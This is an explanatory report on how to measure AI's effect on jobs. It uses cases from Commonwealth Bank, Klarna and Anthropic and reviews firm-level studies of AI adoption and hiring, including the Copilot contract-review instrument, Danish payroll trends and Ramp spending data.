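The bank's estimate looks wrong even if calls did fall by 2,000 a week. If each employee is available for calls for 28 hours a week, as in the earlier help desk example, 45 people supply 1,260 hours, or 38 minutes for each call avoided. At six minutes per call, the bot would have saved 200 hours a week, or about seven jobs. The bank may have expected other savings too, such as shorter calls, but they would have had to be several times larger than those 200 hours to account for all 45 jobs.

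A drop of 2,000 calls is also hard to detect. If the 2,400 employees averaged 100 calls a week each, the bank received 240,000 calls a week, and 2,000 is less than 1% of that. Call centre planners consider a forecast error of 5% very good, so a quiet few weeks could easily look like an effect of the bot. Nor does the later rise in calls prove that the bot failed, since calls might have risen even more without it. The bank could have tested the bot's effect by sending a random share of callers straight to staff and counting how many of the others still needed a person.

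If Commonwealth Bank's redundancies had gone ahead, headcount would have fallen by 45 while overtime and team leaders covered some of the work. Particle.news' *CBA Reverses AI-Linked Job Cuts, Apologizes to 45 Staff* reports that the union also alleged the bank was hiring for similar jobs in India, which the bank disputed. The bank still expects its jobs to change, and in February 2026 it described a three-year, A$90 million programme that includes helping employees find other roles within the bank (Commonwealth Bank, 2026).

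### Klarna's return to human agents

In early 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, introduced a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all chats. Klarna said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents.

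That figure is an estimate converted from the number of conversations, not a count of people who left. If 700 human agents each worked 160 hours a month, they would have about three minutes for each of 2.3 million conversations, which is plausible for simple questions that an agent handles several at a time. But, as with Salesforce's agents, some of those customers might never have contacted a person, and the assistant may not have solved their problems as well as a person would have.

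Fortune (2024) reported in December that Klarna had stopped hiring and was promising employees part of the productivity gains as higher pay. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the hiring stop had begun about a year earlier. That was before the assistant's launch, so the assistant's results can't have been the original reason for the stop.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting human agents again. According to Sacra, it planned to offer human support as a premium service while AI answered the easy questions. It also tested an Uber-like system in which agents recruited from its customers could log in when needed.

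Klarna's measures had not captured how well the assistant handled difficult problems. The analyst Kate Leggett told CX Dive that customers complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle more complicated questions. Klarna said customer satisfaction had not dropped. Both could be true, because most questions are easy and an average can stay the same while a minority of customers get much worse service. A count of conversations has a similar weakness because a disputed refund counts as much as a question about a payment date. Klarna could have caught the problem by comparing satisfaction and repeat contacts within each type of request.

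Klarna kept most of the automation after it brought back human agents, and its total staff continued to shrink. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). Headcount fell from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*. In February 2026 the workforce was less than half its 2022 size, and Klarna was still letting it shrink through attrition of about 20% a year (Fortune, 2026). Revenue kept growing, reaching $1.01 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (wallstreetONLINE, *Klarna wächst rasant*, 2026), up 12% from a year earlier (Retail-News, *Klarna wächst im dritten Quartal und verringert Nettoverlust*, 2026).

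The fall in Klarna's headcount is a poor measure of what AI saved. If a company with 5,527 employees loses 20% of them each year and replaces nobody, it has about 2,830 left after three years (5,527 × 0.8³), and Klarna ended up with almost the same number. Because Klarna didn't replace the people who left, its headcount would have fallen just as much if its AI assistant had been useless. Klarna did keep operating and more than double its revenue with a smaller staff, which is evidence that it needed fewer people. That evidence is indirect, though, because a payments company's revenue can grow when customers spend more, without creating much extra work.

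The size of the reduction also depends on the starting headcount. Fortune starts from more than 7,000 employees in 2022, which makes the reduction about 58% instead of 47%. That headcount probably dates from before May 2022, when Klarna announced that it would lay off about 10% of its staff, nearly two years before the assistant existed.

### How often companies hire people back

Commonwealth Bank withdrew its redundancies within weeks, so it mostly cancelled a cut rather than rehiring. Klarna did recruit, but it sought a different kind of agent for a narrower set of problems. ITPro describes the bank as one of many companies abandoning plans to automate customer support, but a company that abandons such a plan may never have cut anyone.

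There seems to be no systematic research on how often companies rehire after cuts they attributed to AI. Well-known reversals are a poor guide to the rate. The bank's mistake became public because a union took it to a tribunal, but a company that hires contractors six months after a layoff may never make the news. Successful cuts don't lead to news stories about rehiring either, so the share of reversals could be higher or lower than the known cases suggest.

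A good study would choose companies before anyone knew how their cuts turned out, and follow their payrolls and contractor hours for a year or two. It would match people by the work they do rather than by job title, since a company may rehire a "support agent" as a "customer specialist". It would also need a comparison group of companies that made similar cuts for other reasons, because some companies rehire after ordinary layoffs too.

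### Contractors whom headcount leaves out

Headcount can also understate the labour a model replaces. According to Resultsense (2025), technology took over customer service work at Klarna that had been done by outsourced workers, who were never among its 5,527 employees. The fall of 2,620 in headcount therefore largely excludes the 853 agents in Klarna's claim, and an outsider who looked only at headcount would miss most of the effect on customer service.

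This may also explain why accounts of Klarna's cuts differ. Leggett said the company laid off experienced customer service representatives, while Klarna attributed its smaller workforce largely to attrition. If the representatives worked for an outsourcing company, Klarna could have ended their work without laying off any of its own employees.

The $60 million saving comes to about $70,000 for each of the 853 agents. That seems high for outsourced support if it is an annual figure, but the saving could also cover more than one year or include other savings.

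Other companies have cut outside workers too, including nine of those in the Anthropic customer interviews. An outsider can find such cuts by asking for the hours contractors billed, or by counting the outside workers who log in to the software that holds the cases. Spending on contractors is easier to find in a company's accounts, but it also falls when the supplier lowers its prices or moves the work to a cheaper country. Even the hours don't show how many people lost their jobs, because the supplier may have moved its agents to another client.

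A company can also use contractors and AI together instead of hiring. Anthropic has kept its clerical staff small through AI agents, automated checks and outsourced ticket handling, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary of the company's study of its own workforce. Crediting the small staff entirely to agents would count the outsourced work as labour saved.

### Supervising agents at Anthropic

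*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account available of the work that agents create for people. It reports that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only sessions that employees directed themselves.

The ratio doesn't mean that each employee did the work of seven people. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, explains that the study adds up the time of agents running in parallel and assumes that employees work 40 hours a week. An agent hour also isn't equivalent to a human hour, because the agent might spend it on a task that would take a person ten minutes or a week.

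Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person to respond. Waiting uses no human labour, so it shouldn't be counted in labour per case. But it suggests that giving each employee more agents won't increase output much unless the agents need less attention. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

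Employees also spent a larger share of their sessions with Claude managing agents instead of doing the work itself. This includes writing instructions, reviewing plans for other agents and building dashboards to monitor them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that this share rose from 10% to 22%. Bot Mutiny gives the 22% as a share of employees' time instead of sessions, which changes the estimate of how long they spend supervising agents. If an employee spends ten hours a week in equally long sessions, 22% of them takes 2.2 hours, while 22% of a 40-hour week is 8.8 hours.

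Wilmers and colleagues also calculated how long it would take to read everything the agents wrote, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the weekly results by department.

| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output |
|---|---:|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours, so engineers can't be reading all the output. The table therefore shows how much employees have to leave unread or give to another agent to check, rather than how much time they spend on supervision. To measure supervision time, the company would need to record how long people spend reading and correcting the output. Calendar data give a partial check. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, but some of the increase came from the company's rapid growth.

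The study found little sign that agents created extra repair work. Park reports that people deleted or reversed agents' code about as often as employees' code. The comparison is fairly convincing because it was between code submitted by the same person, in the same month and for the same part of the software. However, the study tracked deletions for only 90 days, and employees may have kept the riskiest changes for themselves.

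The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires also fell, from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. The junior share of hires in other departments changed little, so a general move away from junior staff probably doesn't explain the drop. When the company surveyed its managers in April 2026, about one in three in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said AI had led them to hire fewer people.

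The number of junior technical staff can rise even as their share falls. According to the study, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the company tripled in size in a year while technical staff fell from 61% of employees to 56%. If a company with those shares grew from 1,000 people to 3,000, its junior technical staff would rise from about 128 to 235. If the junior share of technical staff had not changed, it would have had about 353. The change in hiring practice therefore accounts for roughly 118 fewer junior employees, though AI may not have caused all of that difference.

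The study is mostly about technical work at a company that sells AI, which limits how far its results apply to operational work. Claims handling has fixed steps and much less text to review, and an insurer can audit a sample of claims instead of reading everything, so supervision could take a smaller share of the insurer's staff time. But Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier study that its engineers had early access to the best tools, so employees elsewhere may need more time to get the same results.

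Outside researchers were more critical. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the study was "written from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares" and had no independent assessment. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it shortsighted to hire fewer beginners while giving software work to AI. Posada's criticism is a good reason to be careful with the productivity claims. It applies less to the findings on supervision, since a company advertising its agents gains little by reporting that the agents spend most of their time waiting for people.

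### A measure that follows the work

To allow for all these changes, an outsider can calculate labour per case from four kinds of hours:

**labour per case = (employee + contractor + supervision + repair hours) ÷ cases closed correctly**

Employee hours here are the time employees spend handling cases, including overtime and help from other departments. Supervision includes audits and time spent managing agents. Each hour should count only once, so the hours a contractor spends repairing errors belong under either contractors or repair. Customers' time doesn't belong in the total, but the company should report it separately if customers now have more to do.

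Suppose the hypothetical insurer correctly closes 300,000 claims both before and after introducing an agent, and reduces its claims team from 125 people to 75.

| Hours per year | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employees handling claims | 200,000 | 120,000 |
| Contractors | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Supervision | 0 | 12,000 |
| Repair | 5,000 | 11,000 |
| Total | 215,000 | 173,000 |
| Minutes per claim | 43 | 34.6 |

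Headcount on the claims team fell by 40%, but labour per claim fell by only about 20%. At 1,600 hours per person, the insurer saved the work of 26 people instead of 50. If it had started with 60,000 contractor hours and ended with none, the saving would have been 46%, more than the fall in headcount.

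## Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not

Researchers can use labour per case to tell whether one insurer's model saved work, but they have to compare many companies to find out whether those that use AI generally hire fewer people. Simply comparing adopters, the firms that a study counts as using AI, with firms that don't use it can mislead, because firms choose whether to adopt AI and those that do usually already differ from the rest.

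### How adopters differ from other firms

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, measured these differences at 5,414 large firms. All were already customers of GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform where programmers store and review code. In January 2023 GitHub began offering such customers a version of Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code and answers questions about it. The table uses data from before the launch to compare firms that bought Copilot by June 2025 with firms that didn't.

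| Before the launch | Later adopters | Other firms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of firms | 3,368 | 2,046 |
| Average headcount | 10,754 | 4,218 |
| Headcount growth, 2021 to 2022 | 10.5% | 5.4% |
| Monthly hires as a share of headcount | 2.80% | 2.15% |
| Technical staff as a share of headcount | 14.2% | 10.1% |

Economists call this problem selection into adoption, and it extends beyond programming tools. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found that larger Danish firms and those with better digital infrastructure were more likely to adopt AI. In the four-country executive survey, Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use among younger and more productive firms.

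Difference-in-differences can deal with the gap in size but not with the gap in growth, which probably violates the parallel trends assumption.

Raymond and Dillon show how misleading these comparisons can be. They compared firms that later adopted AI with other firms, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Adopters' hiring of technical staff, who build and run software, fell by about 10% relative to the other firms, while their technical headcount rose by about 7%. Both changes probably come from the technology boom of 2021. Adopters hired unusually many people during the boom, so their hiring had further to fall afterwards, but most of the people they had hired stayed. Someone who overlooked the boom could use the fall in hiring to argue that AI cuts hiring, or the rise in headcount to argue that it creates jobs.

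Hiring also fell at firms that never bought Copilot, from a monthly rate of 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Anyone who looked only at adopters would have blamed AI for a decline that happened in both groups.

### Measurement errors, early reactions and spillovers

Even if adopters and other firms were growing at the same rate, a study could put some firms in the wrong group. A survey may count a firm as an adopter because one employee uses a chatbot, and staff at a firm counted as a non-adopter may use AI without telling their managers. Suppose AI cuts a firm's hiring by 10%, but it is used by 90% of the firms counted as adopters and 30% of those counted as non-adopters. Hiring then falls by 9% in the first group and 3% in the second, so the estimated effect is 6% instead of 10%.

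Firms may also change their hiring before they start using a model. Klarna, for example, stopped hiring months before it launched its customer service assistant. In the earlier example of the insurer's two offices, the estimate was that the model avoided ten hires. If managers in the north had expected the model and hired 30 people instead of 40 in the year before, hiring would have fallen by eight in both offices and the estimated effect would have been zero.

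Adopters can also affect hiring at the firms they are compared with. If an insurer with a model wins customers from a rival without one, the rival hires fewer people, and the insurer's own fall in hiring looks smaller by comparison. The comparison can also overstate the fall. If the insurer avoids 10 hires and the rival fills 4 vacancies with people the insurer would have hired, the gap between them is 14, although the insurer avoided only 10 hires.

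### Danish firms and their earlier growth

In *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (2026), Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler of Denmark's central bank account for the difference in growth by comparing each firm with its own past. Their study covers firms in all kinds of industries.

The researchers first used an official survey, which had asked Danish firms about AI since 2022, to identify firms that began using AI in 2023. They wanted early adopters because employment changes slowly. Waiting would also have made it harder to find a comparison group, because firms without AI were becoming unusual as the share of surveyed firms using it rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025.

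Next, they used each firm's employment in 2021 and 2022 to estimate its existing trend. They then used a government register of every wage payment in Denmark to measure how far the firm's employment deviated from that trend each month. They compared these deviations between adopters and non-adopters in the same month and narrowly defined industry.

A hypothetical example shows why the trend matters. Two groups of firms each employ 1,000 people in January 2023. The adopters had been growing by 6% a year and the non-adopters by 2%.

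| After two years | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employment if the earlier trend had continued | 1,124 | 1,040 |
| Actual employment | 1,045 | 1,030 |
| Distance from the trend | −7% | −1% |

Employment at the adopters was further below its own trend than employment at the non-adopters, by an estimated 6%. A simple comparison of growth would instead suggest that AI created jobs, because the adopters grew more than the non-adopters.

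Bonin and colleagues' actual estimate was also about −6% after two years, and about −11% by late 2025. The −11% is a gap in the level of employment, although the paper's cover describes it as an 11% reduction in employment growth. In the example, a 6% gap removes about half of the adopters' expected growth.

The result depended on monthly data. When Bonin and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same firms' annual accounts, the estimates were consistent with anything from an 8% fall to a 5% rise.

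Almost all of the gap came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving. The number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell about 24% below trend. Wages didn't change relative to trend.

The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 FTEs, which were about 15% below trend by late 2025. The fastest-growing small adopters kept up with the fastest-growing non-adopters, and the clearest shortfall was among firms with middling growth. Large adopters' total headcount stayed on trend, which hid a shift in employment from occupations with high AI exposure to other occupations.

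Among adopters of all sizes, employment fell about 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below trend in others, as one would expect if AI were replacing labour. But if those figures average out to the overall 11%, exposed occupations make up only about 22% of the jobs, and roughly half of the shortfall is in occupations where AI should matter less. Some of that half could be support staff whom smaller teams no longer need, or it could have nothing to do with AI.

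Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. A firm's choices about AI and employment may both follow from one strategy, as at JPMorganChase, where managers discouraged hiring while they expanded AI. About half of the Danish adopters reported that AI had not yet been profitable. These firms may have held back hiring because they expected savings later, or something else may have slowed their growth.

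The trends may also be too steep, because they rest on only two years, when many firms were growing quickly after the pandemic. If adopters' growth was further above normal than other firms' growth, as it seems to have been among Copilot's buyers, adopters would fall behind their trends faster than other firms would, even if AI had no effect. The gap widened roughly in a straight line, which fits this explanation as well as it fits a steadily growing effect of AI. Adopters and non-adopters followed their trends almost identically before 2023, but this does little to rule out the problem because the researchers fitted the trends to those same years.

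The size of the estimate also depends on the method. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, June 2026), an earlier version, estimated a fall of about 8% over two years. The estimate rose to about 14% when the researchers gave more weight to non-adopters that had resembled adopters in size, working hours and pay before 2023. All the versions show lower employment at adopters, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. So far, the shortfall is too small to show up in Denmark's total employment.

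### Contract reviews that changed when firms adopted Copilot

To separate the effect of AI from the effects of a firm's other plans, researchers need what economists call an instrument, something that makes some firms adopt AI earlier than others but is otherwise unrelated to their hiring. Raymond and Dillon used the date of each firm's contract review with GitHub.

At a large company, lawyers, security specialists and purchasing staff usually have to approve new software before programmers can install it. Getting them together takes time, so a contract review, which brings them together anyway, is a convenient time to add Copilot. Before Copilot existed, about 10% of firms added ordinary GitHub licences in a typical month, compared with about 40% around a review.

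The review dates are somewhat like random assignment because GitHub had scheduled them before it launched Copilot. Many were based on the time of year when a firm had signed its first contract, years earlier. So whether a firm's review fell in February or October 2023 should have had little to do with how many programmers it wanted to hire that year.

Firms with early reviews and firms with late reviews had similar past hiring rates, industries and shares of programmers, but they differed in size. GitHub's sales staff earned more commission on larger contracts, so they had approached the biggest customers early in the year, and those customers still had early reviews. The results barely changed when Raymond and Dillon allowed large and small firms to have different hiring trends.

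They then compared firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for theirs. Six months after a review, a firm was 8.6 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than it would have been without the review, and after 12 months the difference was 19.3 points. Economists call this effect on adoption the first stage. In the months before a review, about 4% of the firms still without Copilot adopted it each month, and the rate jumped only in the month of the review. This suggests that upcoming reviews didn't lead firms to adopt early.

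Twelve months after a review, monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower than at firms still waiting. This is an average over all the reviewed firms. For most of them, the review didn't change whether they had Copilot at that point, because they would have bought it anyway or still didn't want it. If a review affects hiring only through Copilot, the whole reduction must come from firms that adopted because of the review. The effect on those firms is

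**effect of adopting = effect of the review on hiring ÷ effect of the review on adoption**

This calculation also converted the effect of access to Alibaba's assistant into the effect of using it. Raymond and Dillon measured hiring in logarithms, so they divided first and then converted the result to a percentage. In their quarterly data, the logarithm of hiring fell by 0.073 and the share of firms with Copilot rose by 0.215. Dividing gives −0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.340. Since e^(−0.340) is about 0.71, firms that adopted because of a review hired about 29% fewer technical staff.

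The paper's summary of its results puts this 29% next to the 7.6%, but the two figures come from different versions of the analysis.

| A year after the review | Monthly data | Quarterly data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Technical hiring at all reviewed firms | −7.6% | −7.0% |
| Share of firms with Copilot | +19.3 points | +21.5 points |
| Technical hiring at firms that adopted because of the review | −34% | −29% |

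For a firm with the average of 55 technical hires a quarter, a 29% reduction means about 39 hires.

The 29% fall is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%, so the data don't rule out that adoption had no effect. The 7.6% fall is more certain, but its interval, from about 0.5% to 14%, only narrowly excludes zero. Of the 13 monthly estimates from the review onwards, only the last two are clearly different from zero. The evidence that hiring fell somewhat after reviews is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the fall at each adopting firm.

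The 29% also applies only to firms that adopted because of a review. Firms that bought Copilot as soon as they could may have reacted differently, for example because they had more ideas for new software and wanted to keep hiring.

Technical hiring across the sample fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, from 55.3 hires a quarter to 39.2. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot accounts for 19% of this decline if it reduced hiring only at firms that a review prompted to adopt it, and 51% if every adopter reacted in the same way. Other likely causes include higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

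### Fewer hires but no clear change in headcount

Reviews had no clear effect on separations. The estimate was a rise of 2.9%, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12%. Technical headcount didn't change detectably either, which is consistent with the fall in hiring. The average firm had 823 technical employees and hired 17.7 a month. A 7.6% cut is 1.35 fewer hires a month, or 16 over a year, which is about 2% of technical headcount. The study estimated a 1.6% fall in headcount, too small to distinguish from zero, so a researcher who had looked only at headcount could have concluded that Copilot had no effect.

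Firms also seem to have wanted fewer people, rather than having trouble finding them. They had about 14% fewer open technical job postings a year after a review, although this estimate is imprecise, and the postings did not clearly stay open longer. There is also no sign that firms moved the work to India, their main offshore location. Hiring there may have fallen slightly more than at home, but the estimates are too rough to be sure.

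A contract review could still coincide with something else that reduces hiring, such as an annual budget. Raymond and Dillon tested this by pretending that each firm's review had taken place a year earlier, before Copilot was on sale. They found no significant effect on hiring. However, they could follow firms for only two quarters after these pretend reviews, and the real fall in hiring was clearest after about a year. At two quarters, the estimated fall was 3.2% after a pretend review and 4.9% after a real one. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, so the test does little to rule out a budget effect.

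The results for other jobs are more convincing. Almost all the firms employed accountants, and hiring of accountants did not fall after a review. A general budget cut or hiring freeze would probably have reduced that hiring too. Among technical staff, the decline came mainly from junior jobs with a lot of coding, the work that Copilot was best at. A cut to the whole technology budget would not obviously fall mainly on those jobs.

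Dillon works for Microsoft, which profits from selling Copilot, but this also let the researchers see which firms had bought it. Their employment data, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, were less exact. In a check of 100 automatic matches between GitHub's customers and these data, only 83 were correct. The researchers later filtered out some of the bad matches. The rest probably make the effect harder to detect rather than create a false one, because a firm's review date can't affect hiring at an unrelated company.

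The estimated effect can depend on the choice of instrument. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues used adoption rates at similar US firms as an instrument for AI adoption in the EU and found no adverse effect on employment.

### Applying the Copilot results to operational work

Raymond and Dillon studied programming at large companies, and their data end in June 2025, so the 29% is not a direct estimate for claims handlers. During that period, Copilot mostly completed lines of code and answered questions, while a programmer stayed in charge. Companies can now use agents that close some cases without a person, which could reduce hiring more.

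Demand also differs between programming and operational work. When writing code costs less, a company may build more software, which creates work for some of the programmers it would otherwise not have needed. An insurer that handles claims faster doesn't receive more of them unless it wins new customers. This is another reason to expect a larger effect in operational work. But operational teams also have limits that programmers seldom face, such as having to cover a help desk at night, and older software may already have automated their easiest tasks.

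The order of events probably does carry over to operational work. Both the Danish firms and Copilot's buyers reduced hiring without a clear rise in separations, as the earlier calculation of hires avoided predicts when attrition can absorb the saving. Headcount should fall faster in operational work because turnover is often higher. At the Copilot firms, a year's technical hires equalled about 26% of technical headcount, so cutting them by 29% for a full year would reduce headcount by about 7.5%. A call centre that replaces half its staff each year would shrink by about 14.5% after the same cut.

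The two studies appear to disagree about large firms because they measure different things. Total employment at large Danish adopters stayed on trend, even as these firms shifted away from exposed occupations. The Copilot result concerns hiring for a small part of the workforce, at firms that employed more than 10,000 people on average. An analyst studying a large insurer should therefore look at hiring into the claims team before the company's total headcount.

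Researchers could use the same method for operational work, because suppliers of claims or customer service software also sell AI features to existing customers when contracts come up for review. They would need data on thousands of customers, since the estimated effect of adoption had a very wide interval even with 5,414 firms. They would also need payroll records like Denmark's, because claims handlers are probably less likely than programmers to keep their LinkedIn profiles up to date.

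### Estimating exposure to agents from share prices

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) offers broader but less direct evidence for the period after June 2025, when the use of agents grew quickly. It infers each company's exposure to agents from its share price rather than observing which companies use them.

The researchers used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to hundreds of AI models. To estimate how fast the use of agents was growing, they calculated the weekly growth in the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, in responses that ended with the model calling on other software, for example to search a database. They then measured how each company's share price moved with that growth over 26 weeks, after allowing for movements in the whole stock market. They call the result the company's agentic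 beta. A high beta means that the share price tended to do better in weeks when agent use grew faster.

Borri and colleagues compared these betas with later growth in job postings at 1,784 listed companies, which published 34.8 million US postings between January 2022 and July 2026. They report that a company with a beta one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine months. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one that ranks above five-sixths of the others.

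Companies that expect to hire less may also have share prices that behave differently, so Borri and colleagues added a test around a single event. On 29 September 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a programming agent that could work on longer tasks. Companies with a beta one standard deviation higher just before the release had 4.73% lower growth in job postings over the following six months. The researchers found no clear relationship between these betas and postings before the release.

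The test still depends on parallel trends. Investors may have favoured companies that were already planning to control costs, and those companies might have advertised fewer jobs anyway. Using betas from before the release doesn't solve this problem.

The beta is also a weak sign of adoption. A company's share price may rise with agent use because the company sells computer equipment or because investors are optimistic about technology that week. Companies with higher betas were more likely to mention AI agents in their financial reports, but only by 1.39 percentage points for each standard deviation, compared with an average of 5.5%. Job postings also measure hiring imperfectly, since a company can fill several positions from one advertisement or withdraw it without hiring anyone.

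The timing only partly supports the idea that agents reduced hiring. After the release, postings at companies with higher betas fell behind those at companies with lower betas. The gap was largest in January and February 2026, when it exceeded 7% for each standard deviation of beta. By June it had narrowed to about 5%, although agents were processing more than ten times as many tokens on OpenRouter as in January. The monthly estimates are imprecise, and companies may have adjusted their hiring plans only once, but if the effect of agents were growing, the gap should have widened.

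## Why some studies find unchanged or faster hiring at adopters

The Danish central bank's study and the Copilot study both found less hiring at firms that adopted AI. Other researchers found no difference, and one team found that the firms that spent the most on AI grew faster than similar firms. The results differ partly because the researchers counted different firms as adopters and compared them with different groups. Many also measured headcount, which can rise even when AI reduces the labour a firm needs per case.

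### Heavy spenders on AI that grew faster

Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, can see which of its customers pay for AI. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked these payments to employment at 21,559 US firms, using data that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. The study counts a firm as an adopter from the start of its first three consecutive months of spending at least $100 a month on AI.

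The researchers split the 5,633 adopters by AI spending per employee in those three months. The top third, the heavy spenders, paid an average of about $34 per employee a month, and the rest paid about $3. They then compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that had not yet adopted AI but later did.

| | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average headcount before adoption | 193 | 27 |
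| Median growth in the year before adoption | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Effect on total headcount | No clear change | +10.2% |
| Effect on entry-level headcount | No clear change | +12.0% |
| Effect on customer service headcount | No clear change | +6.3% |
| Effect on operations headcount | No clear change | No clear change |

The 10.2% is an average over the two years after adoption. The gap widened from about 2% after three months to 32% after 18 months. *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) suggests that AI lets a small firm build software or do analysis that previously required hiring specialists, so the firm can take on more business and hire people for that.

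For a firm of 27 people, a 10.2% gain is about three jobs. The gain was clear only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies, where heavy spenders grew by 13.4%. In finance and insurance, the estimate was a 3% fall, but the data are consistent with anything from a 17% fall to a 14% rise, so they are very weak evidence of what happens when an insurer automates claims.

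A firm that grows because of AI may still need less labour per case. Suppose the hypothetical insurer's model cuts handling time from 40 minutes to 30 per claim, and lower costs help it win customers, so claims rise from 300,000 to 500,000. The insurer now needs 156 handlers instead of 125, but would have needed 208 to handle the same claims without the model. Headcount has risen by 25% even though labour per claim has fallen by 25%. Kharazian and colleagues did not measure output, so their results can't show whether this happened at Ramp's customers.

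### No clear difference in Europe or in US job postings

In *Artificial Intelligence*, European Central Bank (ECB) economists Lebastard and Sondermann (2026) compared euro area firms that used AI with firms that didn't. They used survey answers from about 5,000 firms in 2025 and adjusted for size, age, sector, country and changes in sales, profit and investment. Overall, AI users were about as likely as non-users to be adding or cutting staff. Firms that made significant use of AI were about 4% more likely to add staff, and firms that invested in it were nearly 2% more likely. Small firms accounted for the difference.

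These figures describe how many firms grew, not how many people they hired. The survey also can't show whether the firms started using AI before they started growing.

In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Liu and Webber looked at US job postings from September 2023 to November 2025. They first compared 72 industries by the share of businesses that told the Census Bureau they used AI. Industries with more AI use did not go on to advertise fewer jobs.

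Liu and Webber then looked at about a million firms and measured adoption by the share of each firm's earlier postings that asked for AI skills. Firms with a higher share advertised slightly more jobs over the next six months, but not a year later. Even if AI caused the whole difference, it would have raised postings by at most 0.13%. They treat this as zero and don't claim that the relationship is causal.

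Job postings that ask for AI skills are a better measure of adoption at individual software developers than at individual insurers. An insurer that buys a claims model from a supplier may never advertise for AI skills, so it would look like a non-adopter. The total number of postings could also stay the same if the insurer advertised for fewer claims handlers and more salespeople.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that French firms reporting intensive AI use had about the same total employment as other firms. Across France, permanent hires of young people fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but contract terminations also fell, so total employment could hide the drop in hiring.

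### Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard looked at hires and departures separately. In a survey of Danish workers, they asked whether employers encouraged the use of chatbots, and they linked the answers to payroll records from about 7,000 workplaces. They compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't, from before the release of ChatGPT until December 2024.

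The two groups showed no difference in employment, wage bills, hires or separations. The estimates rule out changes of more than 2% in earnings or working hours. The result held at workplaces that also provided a company chatbot and training, and across the 11 occupations in the survey.

New work may have absorbed some of the time saved. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking the quality of the output or whether its use followed the rules, and another 26% involved fitting the tools into existing work. For an insurer, time spent on either would count towards labour per case if it was part of handling claims.

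### Slower growth at listed companies

*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026), a study of listed companies, reports findings in the opposite direction. It analyses earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, at 13,331 companies worldwide from 2010 to 2025. Rice and Guerrini used a language model to find statements that a company was actually using or investing in AI. The model agreed with human labels on 87% of 500 test sentences. They counted a company as an adopter once it had made such statements in two consecutive quarters.

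The researchers matched 1,296 adopters with companies that never adopted but were in the same sector and had similar size, profit margins and past growth. After adoption, employment at the adopters grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than at the matched companies. The researchers also reported results separately for before and after the release of ChatGPT.

| Difference in yearly growth at adopters | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
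|---|---:|---:|
| Employment | −0.3 points (unclear) | −0.7 points |
| Revenue | −1.8 points | +0.7 points (unclear) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 points | +1.6 points (weak evidence) |

Rice and Guerrini interpret this as a sign that AI began to replace labour after ChatGPT. The difference between −0.3 and −0.7 fits that interpretation in direction, but it is probably too small to distinguish from chance, so it is weak evidence that the effect on employment became stronger.

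A slowdown of 0.7 percentage points in headcount growth is easy to miss in one company's accounts. A company with 10,000 employees, 20% attrition and 2% growth hires about 2,200 people a year. If its growth slows by 0.7 points, it hires 70 fewer people, or about 3%, and still grows.

### Earlier studies of AI before chatbots

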